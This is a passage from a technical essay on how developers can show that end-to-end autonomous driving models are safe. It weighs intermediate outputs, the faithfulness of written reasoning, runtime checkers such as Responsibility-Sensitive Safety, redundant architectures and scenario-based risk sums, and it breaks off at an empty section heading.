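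The narrower claim also does not establish which type of system is safer. A pure end-to-end model could hit fewer pedestrians than a modular stack because it responds to details that no engineer thought to define, but its developer would still need more whole-system evidence to show this.

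## Intermediate outputs of end-to-end models as evidence

Many hybrid stacks output a box around the pedestrian, so engineers can measure its miss rate as they would for a modular stack. But the planner in most hybrid stacks does not rely on the box alone, so the miss rate is evidence about the vehicle only if the plan depends on the box.

### How auxiliary supervision works

A shared network turns the sensor data into hidden features, the internal numbers that all later parts use. Several smaller networks, called heads, then turn these features into separate outputs. One head might output boxes around objects, another lane lines, and another the predicted paths of other road users. An occupancy head divides the ground into cells and predicts which cells will be occupied. Another head outputs the driving plan.

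The training recordings come with correct answers for each head, and a loss measures how far the head's output is from the correct answer. Kapse gives the total loss for an early system from Uber as

L = L_perception + β · L_planning

where β sets how much planning errors count. *UniTeD*, a research system from 2026, has a separate weight λ for each of its four tasks, as *UniTeD* (2026) sets out:

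L = λ_det L_det + λ_mot L_mot + λ_map L_map + λ_plan L_plan

The terms stand for detection, motion prediction, mapping and planning. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. If the network misses the pedestrian beside the van, the detection loss rises, and training corrects the shared network as well as the detection head, which can give the planning head better features. Without the detection loss, the network could learn about pedestrians only indirectly, from recordings in which a human driver braked for one.

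However, neither formula has a term for agreement between the box and the plan. A network could achieve a low total loss by calculating them from unrelated features, and on an unfamiliar street one could fail while the other still worked. Developers can link the two. In GM's design, according to Agarwal, training can use the perception outputs to penalise plans that lead to collisions.

### What the extra tasks do for driving

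*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) presented UniAD, an influential early system of this type. It converts camera images into a grid of features seen from above. Separate parts then track road users, map lanes, and predict paths and occupancy. Most of these parts exchange learned vectors instead of finished boxes. The planner produces a path from a vector for the car itself, a navigation command and the grid features. A final step moves this path away from cells predicted to be occupied.

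The researchers trained versions with different tasks and tested them on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives:

| Tasks in training | Average distance from the human driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Planning, tracking, mapping and path prediction | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| The same tasks and occupancy | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| All five tasks, with separate heads | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

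The version with separate heads had more than twice the collision rate of the full UniAD, although its tracking score was almost the same (0.356, compared with 0.358) and both versions scored 0.302 on lane mapping. Its predictions of paths and occupancy were worse. An engineer who looked only at the tracking and lane scores would have had no reason to prefer either version.

These were open-loop tests, in which a collision means the planned path overlaps a recorded object. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) describes a small network that, like the one on nuPlan, did well on such tests without any information about other road users. The table is therefore weak evidence about driving on a real road.

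Later results vary. *PRIX* (2025) reports a score of 70.4 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark for a network trained only to plan, and successively higher scores as the researchers added object detection, classification and segmentation. But *MAP* (2025) found that removing some modules from its baseline system made little difference. Its own slimmer model did relatively badly on collisions, possibly because it had no tracking, motion prediction or occupancy modules. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) describes a system that needs no manual 3D labels and had a lower collision rate than UniAD over a three-second horizon (0.43% compared with 0.71%).

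Better intermediate outputs can accompany worse plans. In *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026), the full model planned most accurately and had the fewest collisions, but two reduced versions scored better on mapping and on several measures of motion prediction. A developer who chose between these models by their perception scores could have chosen one that plans worse.

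All these experiments varied the network's training, so they show whether learning to detect pedestrians helps a network learn to drive, but not whether the finished network uses its pedestrian detections when it plans.

### What a correct object list proves

The answer depends partly on what information the planner receives. The table distinguishes three designs.

| Design | Planner's information about the scene | What a correct object list shows |
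|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Only the intermediate output | The planner had correct information about the listed objects and no other source that could override it |
| Mixed | The intermediate output and hidden features | The planner had the correct information, but other features may have outweighed it |
| Side branch | Only hidden features | The shared network had registered the objects, but the planner may have ignored them |

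PlanT, which Guan and colleagues describe as planning from object-level representations, is close to a bottleneck. UniAD and GM's design are mixed. *PARA-Drive* (2024) runs its heads in parallel, so its object and map outputs are side branches. Its developers report that this made the system nearly three times faster without compromising interpretability or safety. An engineer can still look at the boxes, but the plan is no longer computed from them.

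The difference matters for a calculation of risk. In encounters with a pedestrian,

P(hit) ≤ P(not detected correctly) + P(hit, given correct detection)

This holds for all three designs. If the design has a bottleneck, engineers can measure the last term by giving the planner millions of artificial object lists, without any images. The other term is the detector's error rate, so this is the same as the modular argument and has the same weaknesses.

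With a mixed design or a side branch, engineers have to run the complete network on realistic sensor data to measure the last term. To show that the car hits fewer than one in 1,000 correctly detected pedestrians, they would need about 3,000 simulated encounters without a collision. But the same number of encounters, chosen without regard to detection, would show the same limit for all pedestrians, so knowing the detector's miss rate would not reduce the amount of testing.

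A mixed design can also drive better than its object list suggests. Hu and colleagues show cases in which UniAD planned a reasonable path around an object it had failed to detect. This is good for safety but weakens the list as evidence, because the hidden features that let a planner compensate for a missing box can also lead it to ignore a correct one.

Waymo's description fits the mixed design best. The part of its model that combines the sensor data outputs both objects and learned embeddings, which are hidden features, for later tasks. Waymo calls the embeddings a "rich interface" between the model's components, and it calls the objects and road elements that the model outputs "materialized structured representations". But it lists only three uses for the structured representations: checking safety on board, running simulations, and providing feedback for evaluation and training. Generating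 the trajectory is not among them, and Waymo does not say in the post how much the trajectory would change if the objects changed.

An intermediate output counts as evidence about the plan only if it is accurate, the plan depends on it, and it covers what matters for safety. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with clear lanes beside it. A list of objects and drivable lanes could be entirely correct without showing that the car should take another route or turn around. Whether an output covers enough also depends on the claim. A pedestrian's position and speed may be enough for a claim about stopping in time, but not for a claim about how the car behaves at an accident scene.

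### Changing the output to see whether the plan changes

Engineers can test whether the car's driving depends on an intermediate output by changing that output while keeping everything else the same. If they delete the box marking a pedestrian and the car brakes exactly as before, the braking did not depend on the box. They can also move the box, or add one where nobody is standing.

UniAD's occupancy map passes a simple version of this test. When Hu and colleagues left out the final step that moves the path away from occupied cells, the average collision rate rose from 0.53% to 0.73%. Engineers can also confirm this dependence in the code, where a written formula calculates the adjustment from the map. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports an early test on another model, in which changing the colour of a traffic light in the model's structured input readily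 changed the driving.

*CausalVAD* (2026) reports a test in which random noise was added to the features that VAD, a successor to UniAD, uses to account for other road users or the map when planning. The strongest noise raised VAD's collision rate from 0.44% to 1.87% when added to the road-user features and to 2.37% when added to the map features, so the plan depended on both. The paper's own model was much less sensitive, with its rate rising from 0.11% to 0.38% and 0.49%, respectively. The paper presents this as an advantage, but a planner that ignored other road users would also be insensitive to noise about them. A more useful test would make a meaningful change, such as removing a pedestrian, and check whether the plan changes appropriately.

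*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) removed other road users one at a time and measured how much the plan changed. The 64 that should have mattered had an average influence of 0.041. Another 150, which the audit flagged as spurious, had a greater influence of 0.056. The remaining 3,151 irrelevant ones had almost none. The planner therefore used information about other road users, but it sometimes relied most on the wrong ones. Masking the flagged road users did not change the influence of the 64 that should have mattered.

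The clearest evidence that a network can register a hazard without using that information properly comes from Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. They studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and outputs a written reason and a driving plan. In the CARLA simulator, they built pairs of scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Given one scene with the obstacle and one without, a simple classifier using the model's hidden features would correctly identify which was which 99.8% of the time.

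The classifier's score was near-perfect, yet 58.1% of the model's plans ran into the space that the obstacle occupied. Such a classifier is in effect a side branch, but a developer could have presented its score as evidence of safety. On real recordings, removing the car's speed and motion history changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

The researchers also ran closed-loop tests in which a vehicle ahead stopped. The car had to brake to avoid a collision in 24 cases, and it hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of them. When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and pushed the plan towards stopping short of it, there were no collisions. The model could therefore produce a safe stop, but often didn't without this help.

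All the hazards were simulated, and the 58.1% is the share of plans that overlapped an obstacle in constructed scenes, not a crash rate. On ordinary recordings, where the objects were mostly parked at the kerb and no braking was needed, only 2.5% of plans overlapped an object. A developer who tested on such recordings would probably not notice the problem.

### Written reasons

Alpamayo models also output a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." This could cover more than a list of boxes, since it can include why something matters. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes another mixed design, which uses text instead of boxes. The model generates its reasoning first, and the trajectory generator receives that reasoning along with the processed images and the car's recent motion.

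NVIDIA trained the model to make its words and actions agree. Software converts the planned path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compares them with the intention stated in the text. The model receives a reward of 1 if both the speed change and the steering match, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this stage of training improved consistency by 37%. But a model can get this reward by writing a sentence that fits a path it would have chosen anyway. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) therefore treats agreement between reasoning and action as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

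Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested agreement and dependence separately in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. To test agreement, they took sentences that announced a move to the left or right and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. To test dependence, they replaced the model's reasoning with text that meant something different, such as a statement that the path was clear and the car need not stop, and measured how much the path changed. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. The table shows the results for three models on the same real driving events, with percentages calculated from the average changes in the path.

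| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Largest effect of changing the meaning, relative to blanking the cameras | Effect of deleting the text, relative to blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's text and path agreed most often, but its path depended more on whether text was present than on what the text said. A possible explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the text and the path. The Alpamayo models' text and paths agreed about as often as expected by chance. Manalu and colleagues report that the Alpamayo-R1 version they tested had not undergone the reinforcement learning that includes the consistency reward, and that Alpamayo-1.5 had undergone reinforcement learning but did no better.

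This measure of agreement may be too strict, because a car that moves slightly left to pass a truck will still end up to the right if the road bends that way. The test of dependence avoids this problem, but its results are also ambiguous. If a pedestrian is in view and someone changes the text to "the path ahead is clear", a good driving model should ignore the text. A small effect from changing the text can therefore be a sign of safe driving, even though it means the text is poor evidence of why the car acts as it does.

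Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove an object that the model had given as a reason. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, so the text did depend on the scene. However, the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the text. Cercola and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they turned a stopped vehicle sideways, eight metres ahead. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the car's planned forward movement increased by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so this result does not isolate the effect of the text.

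The problem also appears in models other than NVIDIA's. Senna, which outputs a driving decision instead of a path, often described the stopped vehicle, but it chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not there was an obstacle. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), leaving out the reasoning barely changed planning scores, while leaving out information about the car's motion and route reduced them sharply.

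The text can still contain useful information about the plan. *Lost in Fog* (2026) degraded the sensor data for Alpamayo-R1 and found that the path deviated 5.3 times as much when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same. Engineers could use a changed explanation as a warning sign even if the words do not influence the path, because the same degraded data may disturb both. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies a related check that compares the reasoning with the path while the car is driving.

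Even this evidence may disappear as developers make the models faster. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, and that some systems therefore move the reasoning into hidden states. Engineers would then have no text to compare with the plan.

### What a safety case for a language-driven model accepts

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two patterns, or reusable templates for part of a safety case, for arguing that such a model is safe. Its example is SimLingo, a research model that drives in CARLA using a camera, comments on its driving and responds to typed instructions. One pattern is for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A developer divides each claim by situation, such as intersections,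 lane changes or reversing, until concrete evidence can support each part.

The method takes this evidence from the system's documentation and outputs. It does not set a minimum rejection rate or test whether SimLingo's commentary influences its driving, and the researchers leave explainability to future work. The claims about instructions depend less on such a test because they concern what the car does. If someone tells the car to reverse while a pedestrian is standing behind it, simulated runs in which it stays put support the claim that it rejects the instruction, whatever it writes. A written refusal alone does not support that claim, since the car might still reverse. The top-level claim applies only to driving in the simulator.

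### Partial restoration or false assurance

Agarwal concludes that readable outputs enable component-level testing and make it easier to find the cause of failures. Pitale and colleagues describe hybrid designs as keeping identifiable modules while losing less information between them. Manalu and colleagues, however, found that written reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving it is supposed to explain. A regulator who sees a correct bounding box and the words "slowing for the pedestrian" could easily assume that both will make the car slow down.

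The optimistic view is right that readable intermediate outputs help engineers find faults, even if the plan doesn't depend entirely on those outputs. If a car hits a pedestrian after drawing a correct bounding box around them, engineers know that the shared network had registered the person, and they can look for the problem in how the planner used that information. Readable outputs also help engineers find recordings of rare events and notice when retraining has made detection worse.

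Establishing a limit on the crash rate requires much more evidence. A bottleneck design can restore most of the modular argument, but it also brings back the loss of information that end-to-end training was meant to avoid. For a mixed design, a developer would have to report both how accurate the intermediate output is and how reliably the plan responds to it. If more than half of all plans run into obstacles that the network has detected, reducing the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% will hardly make the car safer.

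Engineers can also create the missing dependence after training. Cercola and colleagues estimated the obstacle's position from Alpamayo-1.5's own hidden features and used the estimate to push the plan towards stopping in time. At sites not used to develop the method, this reduced the share of plans that ran into the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% they achieved with the exact position. The accuracy of the estimate then directly affects the plan. On images from a different simulator, the method could no longer tell scenes with a hazard from scenes without one. Retraining it on the new images helped, but it still had difficulty distinguishing a stopped vehicle blocking the lane from one driving ahead.

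## Runtime checkers placed around a learned driver

Pushing Alpamayo-1.5's plan towards an earlier stop required access to the network's hidden features, but a runtime checker can work without it. The checker leaves the learned driver unchanged and decides several times a second whether the car may carry out the driver's latest plan.

### The driver, the checker and the fallback

When the pedestrian steps out from behind the van, the system works as follows:

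1. The learned driver proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds. Suppose it has overlooked the pedestrian and proposes to drive on at 40 km/h.
2. The checker compares the trajectory with its own information about the scene and finds that the path runs through the pedestrian.
3. The car discards the trajectory and follows the fallback, a simpler controller that brakes within the lane.
4. Once the danger has passed, the driver takes over again.

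Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this pattern the simplex architecture. The argument for it is an induction like the one for perception contracts. If the car starts in a state from which the fallback can avoid a crash, and the checker accepts a plan only if the fallback could still avoid a crash afterwards, then the car never crashes, whatever the learned driver proposes. Engineers need to verify only the checker and the fallback, so they could retrain an end-to-end driver every week without proving anything new about it.

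The argument has five premises:

1. Every trajectory passes through the checker. Engineers can confirm this from the design.
2. The checker's rules cover the situation the car is in.
3. The fallback is always available and acts quickly enough. In the running example, an extra 0.2 seconds for checking and switching would be enough to cause a collision.
4. The checker's perception is good enough. A checker that has also overlooked the pedestrian will accept the plan.
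5. Other road users behave within the limits that the rules assume. A car with others on all sides cannot avoid a collision if they close in on it.

### A formula for the following distance

The best-known rules for such a checker are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper for Mobileye. Each rule covers one type of situation. It combines a condition that the car can check immediately with a response that avoids a collision, provided that the condition held when the response began. For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap between them exceeds

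d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero, if d is negative.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Longest time the rear car takes to start braking | 0.5 s |
| a | Strongest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Braking that the rear car then applies | 4 m/s² |
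| b_max | Strongest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates for half a second before braking gently. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres before it brakes and 21²/8 = 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops after 20²/16 = 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

Suppose the true gap is 36 metres, but perception reports 41. The driver proposes to accelerate, and the checker accepts the plan because 41 is more than 40.4. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at that moment, it stops 61 metres ahead of where the rear car was when the braking began. The rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop, so it hits the front car at about 21 km/h. Harder braking could still prevent this crash, but the rule no longer guarantees that the car will avoid it.

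Engineers could add 5 metres to the required gap, but they would first have to show that perception never overestimates the gap by more than that. They would also need a limit on speed errors, because overestimating the front car's speed by 2 m/s shortens the calculated required gap by 5.25 metres, slightly more than the error in the example.

### What the proofs cover

Hasuo proves that the rear car will not hit the front car if the gap exceeds d when the response begins. The proof is short because the distance between the cars is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so only those two moments need checking. Hasuo models the cars as points on a line and assumes their positions and speeds are known exactly.

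Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, confirmed the result with KeymaeraX, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. They also proved a similar rule for two cars driving towards each other in one lane. In both cases they showed that the distance is the smallest possible, because with any shorter gap some behaviour within the assumed limits leads to a collision. Their motion model omits tyre friction, and they left sideways movement to future work.

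They also derived a monitor from the proof and tested it on a simulated car with a faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the car kept accelerating even though the gap had become too short. The car then crashed, but braking at the time of the alarm would have prevented the crash.

The guarantee depends on values that somebody chooses. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows from 40.4 to 45.4 metres. The guarantee also doesn't apply if another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, because the gap is too short from the start. RSS treats a reckless cut-in as the other driver's responsibility. It therefore offers a proof that the car does not cause crashes, which is weaker than a limit on how often the car is in one.

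Hasuo also acknowledges that the number of driving situations is huge and that each needs its own rule and proof. Where no rule applies, the car follows the learned driver, so for those situations the developer still needs evidence about the driver itself.

### Checkers at Waymo, Mobileye and NVIDIA

Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, separate and AI-based. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to test every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. However, Waymo wrote in 2025 that the trajectory-generating decoder in its foundation model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". It added that the model's structured outputs allow safety checks while the car is driving, and that the onboard software mirrors the model's structure. The layer therefore probably relies on some of the driver's features, even if its final decision is separate.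 Waymo does not say in either post which sensors the layer uses, how often it rejects a plan or how often it is wrong.

A learned checker can enforce rules that are hard to write as formulas, but engineers can't verify it as they would a distance formula, so they have to test it like any other learned part. Waymo's checker did not stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes in May 2026, possibly because the software did not recognise the construction zones.

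Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design uses three systems. The Primary proposes a plan, the Guardian checks whether it is valid, and the car switches to the Fallback's plan if the Primary's plan is invalid. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz developed this design because a majority vote works only for yes-or-no decisions, whereas three systems may propose three different lanes. They state that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with probability on the order of ε².

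This follows from listing the ways in which the car can end up with a bad plan:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its plan.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian notices, and the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects its plan and the Fallback is wrong.

Each case requires at least two failures, so the total probability is at most 3ε². If each system fails in one hour in 1,000, the combination fails in at most one hour in about 330,000. As with Mobileye's earlier redundancy argument, correlated errors would greatly weaken this result.

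In Mobileye's braking example, the Primary uses cameras, the Guardian uses radar and the Fallback uses lidar, so the checker shares no sensors or features with the driver. Mobileye does not say which sensors the Guardian uses to judge a complete trajectory. Radar alone would hardly be enough to judge a lane whose edges are painted lines.

NVIDIA runs two complete stacks in parallel, an end-to-end stack with its Alpamayo model and a classical stack that it calls a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving, while the classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails. The classical stack has its own perception, so it may well not depend on the end-to-end model's features. It is less clear whether the two stacks use the same cameras.

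RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that both stacks run on a single chip, which would give them a shared cause of failure. It also reports that, according to NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq, the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the end-to-end model's. If that is accurate, the classical stack competes with the learned driver, and the simplex argument applies only if the classical stack can also veto an unsafe plan.

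*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which the parts that propose and score trajectories share all their perception. The system compresses the images from all cameras into a small set of learned vectors. One part of the network uses these vectors to propose trajectories, and another uses the same vectors to score them for safety, comfort and efficiency. The scorer can reject a path through a pedestrian whom the vectors represent, but if the compression has lost the pedestrian, neither part has any information about them.

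Sharing features is therefore less harmful for some mistakes than for others. Alpamayo-1.5 often planned to drive into obstacles that its hidden features encoded. A checker that read the obstacle's position from those features could have caught many of these plans, but it could not have caught a plan to drive into an obstacle that the features did not encode.

### Checkers compared with three equal channels

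A developer could install three complete driving systems that vote, instead of a driver and a checker. In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches for a driverless highway pilot. They assumed that each complex part, such as a driver, checker or fallback, breaks down once in 100,000 hours on average, and that simple parts, such as the switch between driver and fallback, break down a tenth as often.

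In the baseline, 12.5% of the complex parts' failure rate came from shared causes that disabled two or more of them at once. A broken part produced wrong outputs 30% of the time and otherwise produced no output. If no usable plan remained, the car carried out a stored emergency stop, which succeeded 85% of the time. The table ranks the designs by how well they avoided an unsafe outcome and how long they kept driving, over periods of up to 35,000 hours.

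| Design | Safety | Continued driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and fallback, each with its own checker | 1st | 3rd |
| Driver and fallback with one shared checker | 2nd, after a slower start | 5th |
| Three voting channels that rarely disagree | 3rd, after a better start | Joint 1st |
| Driver with a checker, fallback without one | 4th | 4th |
| Three voting channels that sometimes disagree | 5th | Joint 1st |
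| Three voting channels that often disagree | 6th | 6th |

The ranking changes over very long periods. The design with two checkers becomes about as likely to end in an unsafe state as the voting design with few disagreements, because both keep driving after some parts have failed. Designs that stop at the first failure do better in the long run. But the model doesn't include repairs, and a real operator would take a damaged car out of service.

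Changing the share of common-cause failures barely affected how often each design eventually ended in a safe or an unsafe state. A larger share lengthened the average time until the car stopped operating. Drago and colleagues explain that they held each part's total failure rate constant, so more shared failures meant fewer separate ones. These results are therefore weak evidence that common causes are harmless.

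The model also represents failures as permanent breakdowns. It includes disagreements between three working channels but omits cases where a working checker overlooks a pedestrian or rejects a good plan. These may be the most common mistakes for learned perception, and leaving them out favours the designs with checkers. Drago and colleagues describe their parameter values as preliminary estimates and have not validated the results on real vehicles.

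### Needless interventions

In the voting design with the most disagreements, working channels fail to agree once in 10,000 hours, and the car then makes an emergency stop. Since 15% of these stops fail, disagreements alone lead to an unsafe outcome about once in 67,000 hours, which is more often than any single driving channel breaks down.

A checker can cause the same problem by rejecting safe plans. If it tests ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it intervenes needlessly about once every 28 hours. Each time, a driver behind may be too close to brake in time, or the car may stop in front of a fire engine. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make the checker more lenient, much as Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking before the Tempe crash.

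RSS can also make a car drive too cautiously. The 40-metre gap in the example is two seconds long, and in dense traffic other drivers will often move into it. Hasuo notes that the prescribed responses can be quite harsh, and mentions extensions that adjust the balance between safety and comfort or let the car swerve as well as brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a car would have to drive extremely slowly to guard against every child who might run out.

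Mobileye wants regulators to decide how much of this risk is reasonable. Until they do, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, ask developers to be open about how much they accept. For RSS, this would mean publishing values such as b_max and ρ, since a developer can reduce needless braking by assuming that other cars brake less sharply.

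### Where the burden of proof moves

Suppose a learned driver proposes an unsafe plan once every 1,000 hours. Its developer wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these plans get past the checker, so that the car carries out fewer than one unsafe plan per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, the checker must reject 300 unsafe plans without missing one. Waiting for the driver to produce that many would take 300,000 hours of driving, as long as testing the whole vehicle directly.

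The checker reduces the testing needed only if engineers can measure its miss rate in another way. They could give it a path through every pedestrian in existing recordings. This component evidence remains valid when engineers retrain the driver, as long as the checker uses none of the driver's features. It shows how well the checker catches bad plans for pedestrians in general, but the driver's most dangerous plans may involve pedestrians who are hard to see, and the checker may miss these more often too. That is almost certain if the two share features, and less likely if they have separate sensors and training data.

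I think a checker brings back component evidence for end-to-end models by adding a perception module with defined outputs, but most of the burden moves to that module. Mobileye, for example, aims for no failures in its driving decisions, which it bases on RSS, so any remaining failures would have to come from perception.

The burden can still be lighter than in a full modular stack. To prevent collisions, a checker mainly needs the positions and motion of solid objects. In Tempe, a checker that ignored the changing labels and extrapolated the woman's measured positions could have rejected the plan to drive on. But a checker that enforces traffic laws also has to recognise school buses and closed lanes, so its developer faces many of the same problems as the developer of the learned driver.

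## Scenario-based testing between parts and fleet mileage

A checker and a learned driver may each pass their own tests but together stop the car too late when a pedestrian steps out. In scenario-based testing, engineers look for such failures by staging many types of event on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. Each test provides whole-system evidence because the complete vehicle responds, but it covers only one type of situation. To estimate a crash rate, engineers have to combine the results, much as they would combine evidence about parts.

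Developers need such tests most before release, when they have few driverless miles. When Waymo (2020) described its safety methods, its cars had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver. Human drivers would average about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance.

### From a sentence to a single test

Engineers start with a verbal description, called a functional scenario. They turn it into a logical scenario by giving each parameter a range, and into a concrete scenario by choosing one value from each range. For a cut-in on a motorway, the result might look like this:

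| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car from the next lane moves in just ahead of the automated car |
| Logical | Automated car at 25 to 35 m/s, other car 0 to 15 m/s slower, gap of 3 to 75 m when it enters the lane |
| Concrete | Automated car at 30 m/s, other car 10 m/s slower, gap of 20 m |

Suppose the automated car starts braking half a second after the other car enters its lane. By then, the gap in the concrete test has shrunk to 15 metres, and the automated car has to brake at 10²/(2 × 15) = 3.3 m/s², which is moderate. With an initial gap of 10 metres, it would need 10 m/s², about the limit for a car on a dry road. The same sentence therefore describes both an easy test and one that almost no driver could pass.

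A fuller specification would add the weather, the duration of the lane change and the traffic in other lanes. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give 1,000 tests and six give a million, so engineers have to choose which combinations to test.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, reduce the cut-in to two parameters, the gap and the difference in speed between the two cars. They assume the car cutting in keeps a constant speed and does not react to the automated one. They grade each combination by how hard the automated car would have to brake, compared with human drivers in recorded cut-ins, and leave out trivial cases and unavoidable crashes.

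*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The researchers derived 36 concrete tests from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and ran each one three times in simulation. Autoware avoided a collision in every run. However, it passed only 6 of 14 such sets of tests and hit 79% of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

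Liu and colleagues draw a conclusion about all cut-ins from 36 tests by assuming that a car that passes one test would also pass similar ones. They apply this assumption over a smaller range around riskier tests. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reports that performance does not always change smoothly between tested values. A planner might brake at a gap of 15 metres, swerve at 20, and fail to settle on either at 17. Without the assumption, passing 36 randomly chosen cut-ins would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than 8% of all cut-ins.

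This is one reason Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that passing a catalogue of scenarios is weak evidence. They also warned that developers may overfit a system to its tests. Developers can guard against this by drawing new random values for the known scenarios at every release, but that does not test the system on types of scenario that nobody has listed.

A written test may also fail to produce the situation it describes. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues describe running Waymo's car through track tests designed for driver-assistance systems. In one test, a child mannequin runs out from behind parked cars. The Waymo car detected the mannequin before the parked cars hid it, and slowed down in advance. The engineers had to add more vehicles, block the view underneath them and alter the car's map to create the intended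 conflict. In a cut-in test, they reduced the gap from 7.5 metres to 3. The car avoided a collision in every run.

How often a car gets into a dangerous situation depends partly on how it drives. This is a real difficulty for these tests, even though Waymo has an interest in arguing that they do not suit its cars.

### Adding up the risk

Engineers can turn scenario results into a risk estimate with a sum over all types of scenario:

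risk = Σ fᵢ · pᵢ · sᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs, pᵢ is the probability that the car collides in it, and sᵢ is the probability that such a collision causes a serious injury. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a method of this type by de Gelder and colleagues, which estimates the frequencies from driving data and the car's responses from simulation. The table calculates the sum using invented figures for a motorway.

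| Scenario | Occurrences per million miles | Probability of collision | Collisions per million miles | Probability of serious injury | Serious injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 2,000 | 0.005% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Stopped traffic after a bend | 500 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 20% | 0.010 |
| Pedestrian on the motorway | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |
| Total | | | 0.16 | | 0.024 |

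Pedestrians account for one in 2,500 of these encounters but more than a third of the serious injuries. A developer who tested scenarios in proportion to their frequency would run almost no tests involving pedestrians.

The sum also needs a term for scenarios missing from the catalogue, f_u · p_u · s_u. Suppose engineers drive a million miles and every dangerous situation they meet is already in the catalogue. By the rule of three, dangerous situations outside the catalogue could still occur up to three times per million miles. If the car collided in every one of them, and a fifth of the collisions caused serious injuries, they would add 0.6 serious injuries per million miles, 25 times the rest of the sum. If it collided in only 1% of them, they would add 0.006.

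Nobody can measure the collision probability in a situation nobody has described, so a cautious developer has to show that such situations are very rare. To keep the worst case at 0.024, the developer would have to drive 25 million miles without encountering one. An operator can be on board for these miles, because the developer is counting situations rather than crashes.

Scenario frequencies also depend on how the car drives. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that avoids other drivers' blind spots, so those drivers should cut in front of it less often. Frequencies from recordings of human drivers may therefore be wrong for an automated car, and engineers may have to measure them again after changing the planner.

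### Where the scenarios come from

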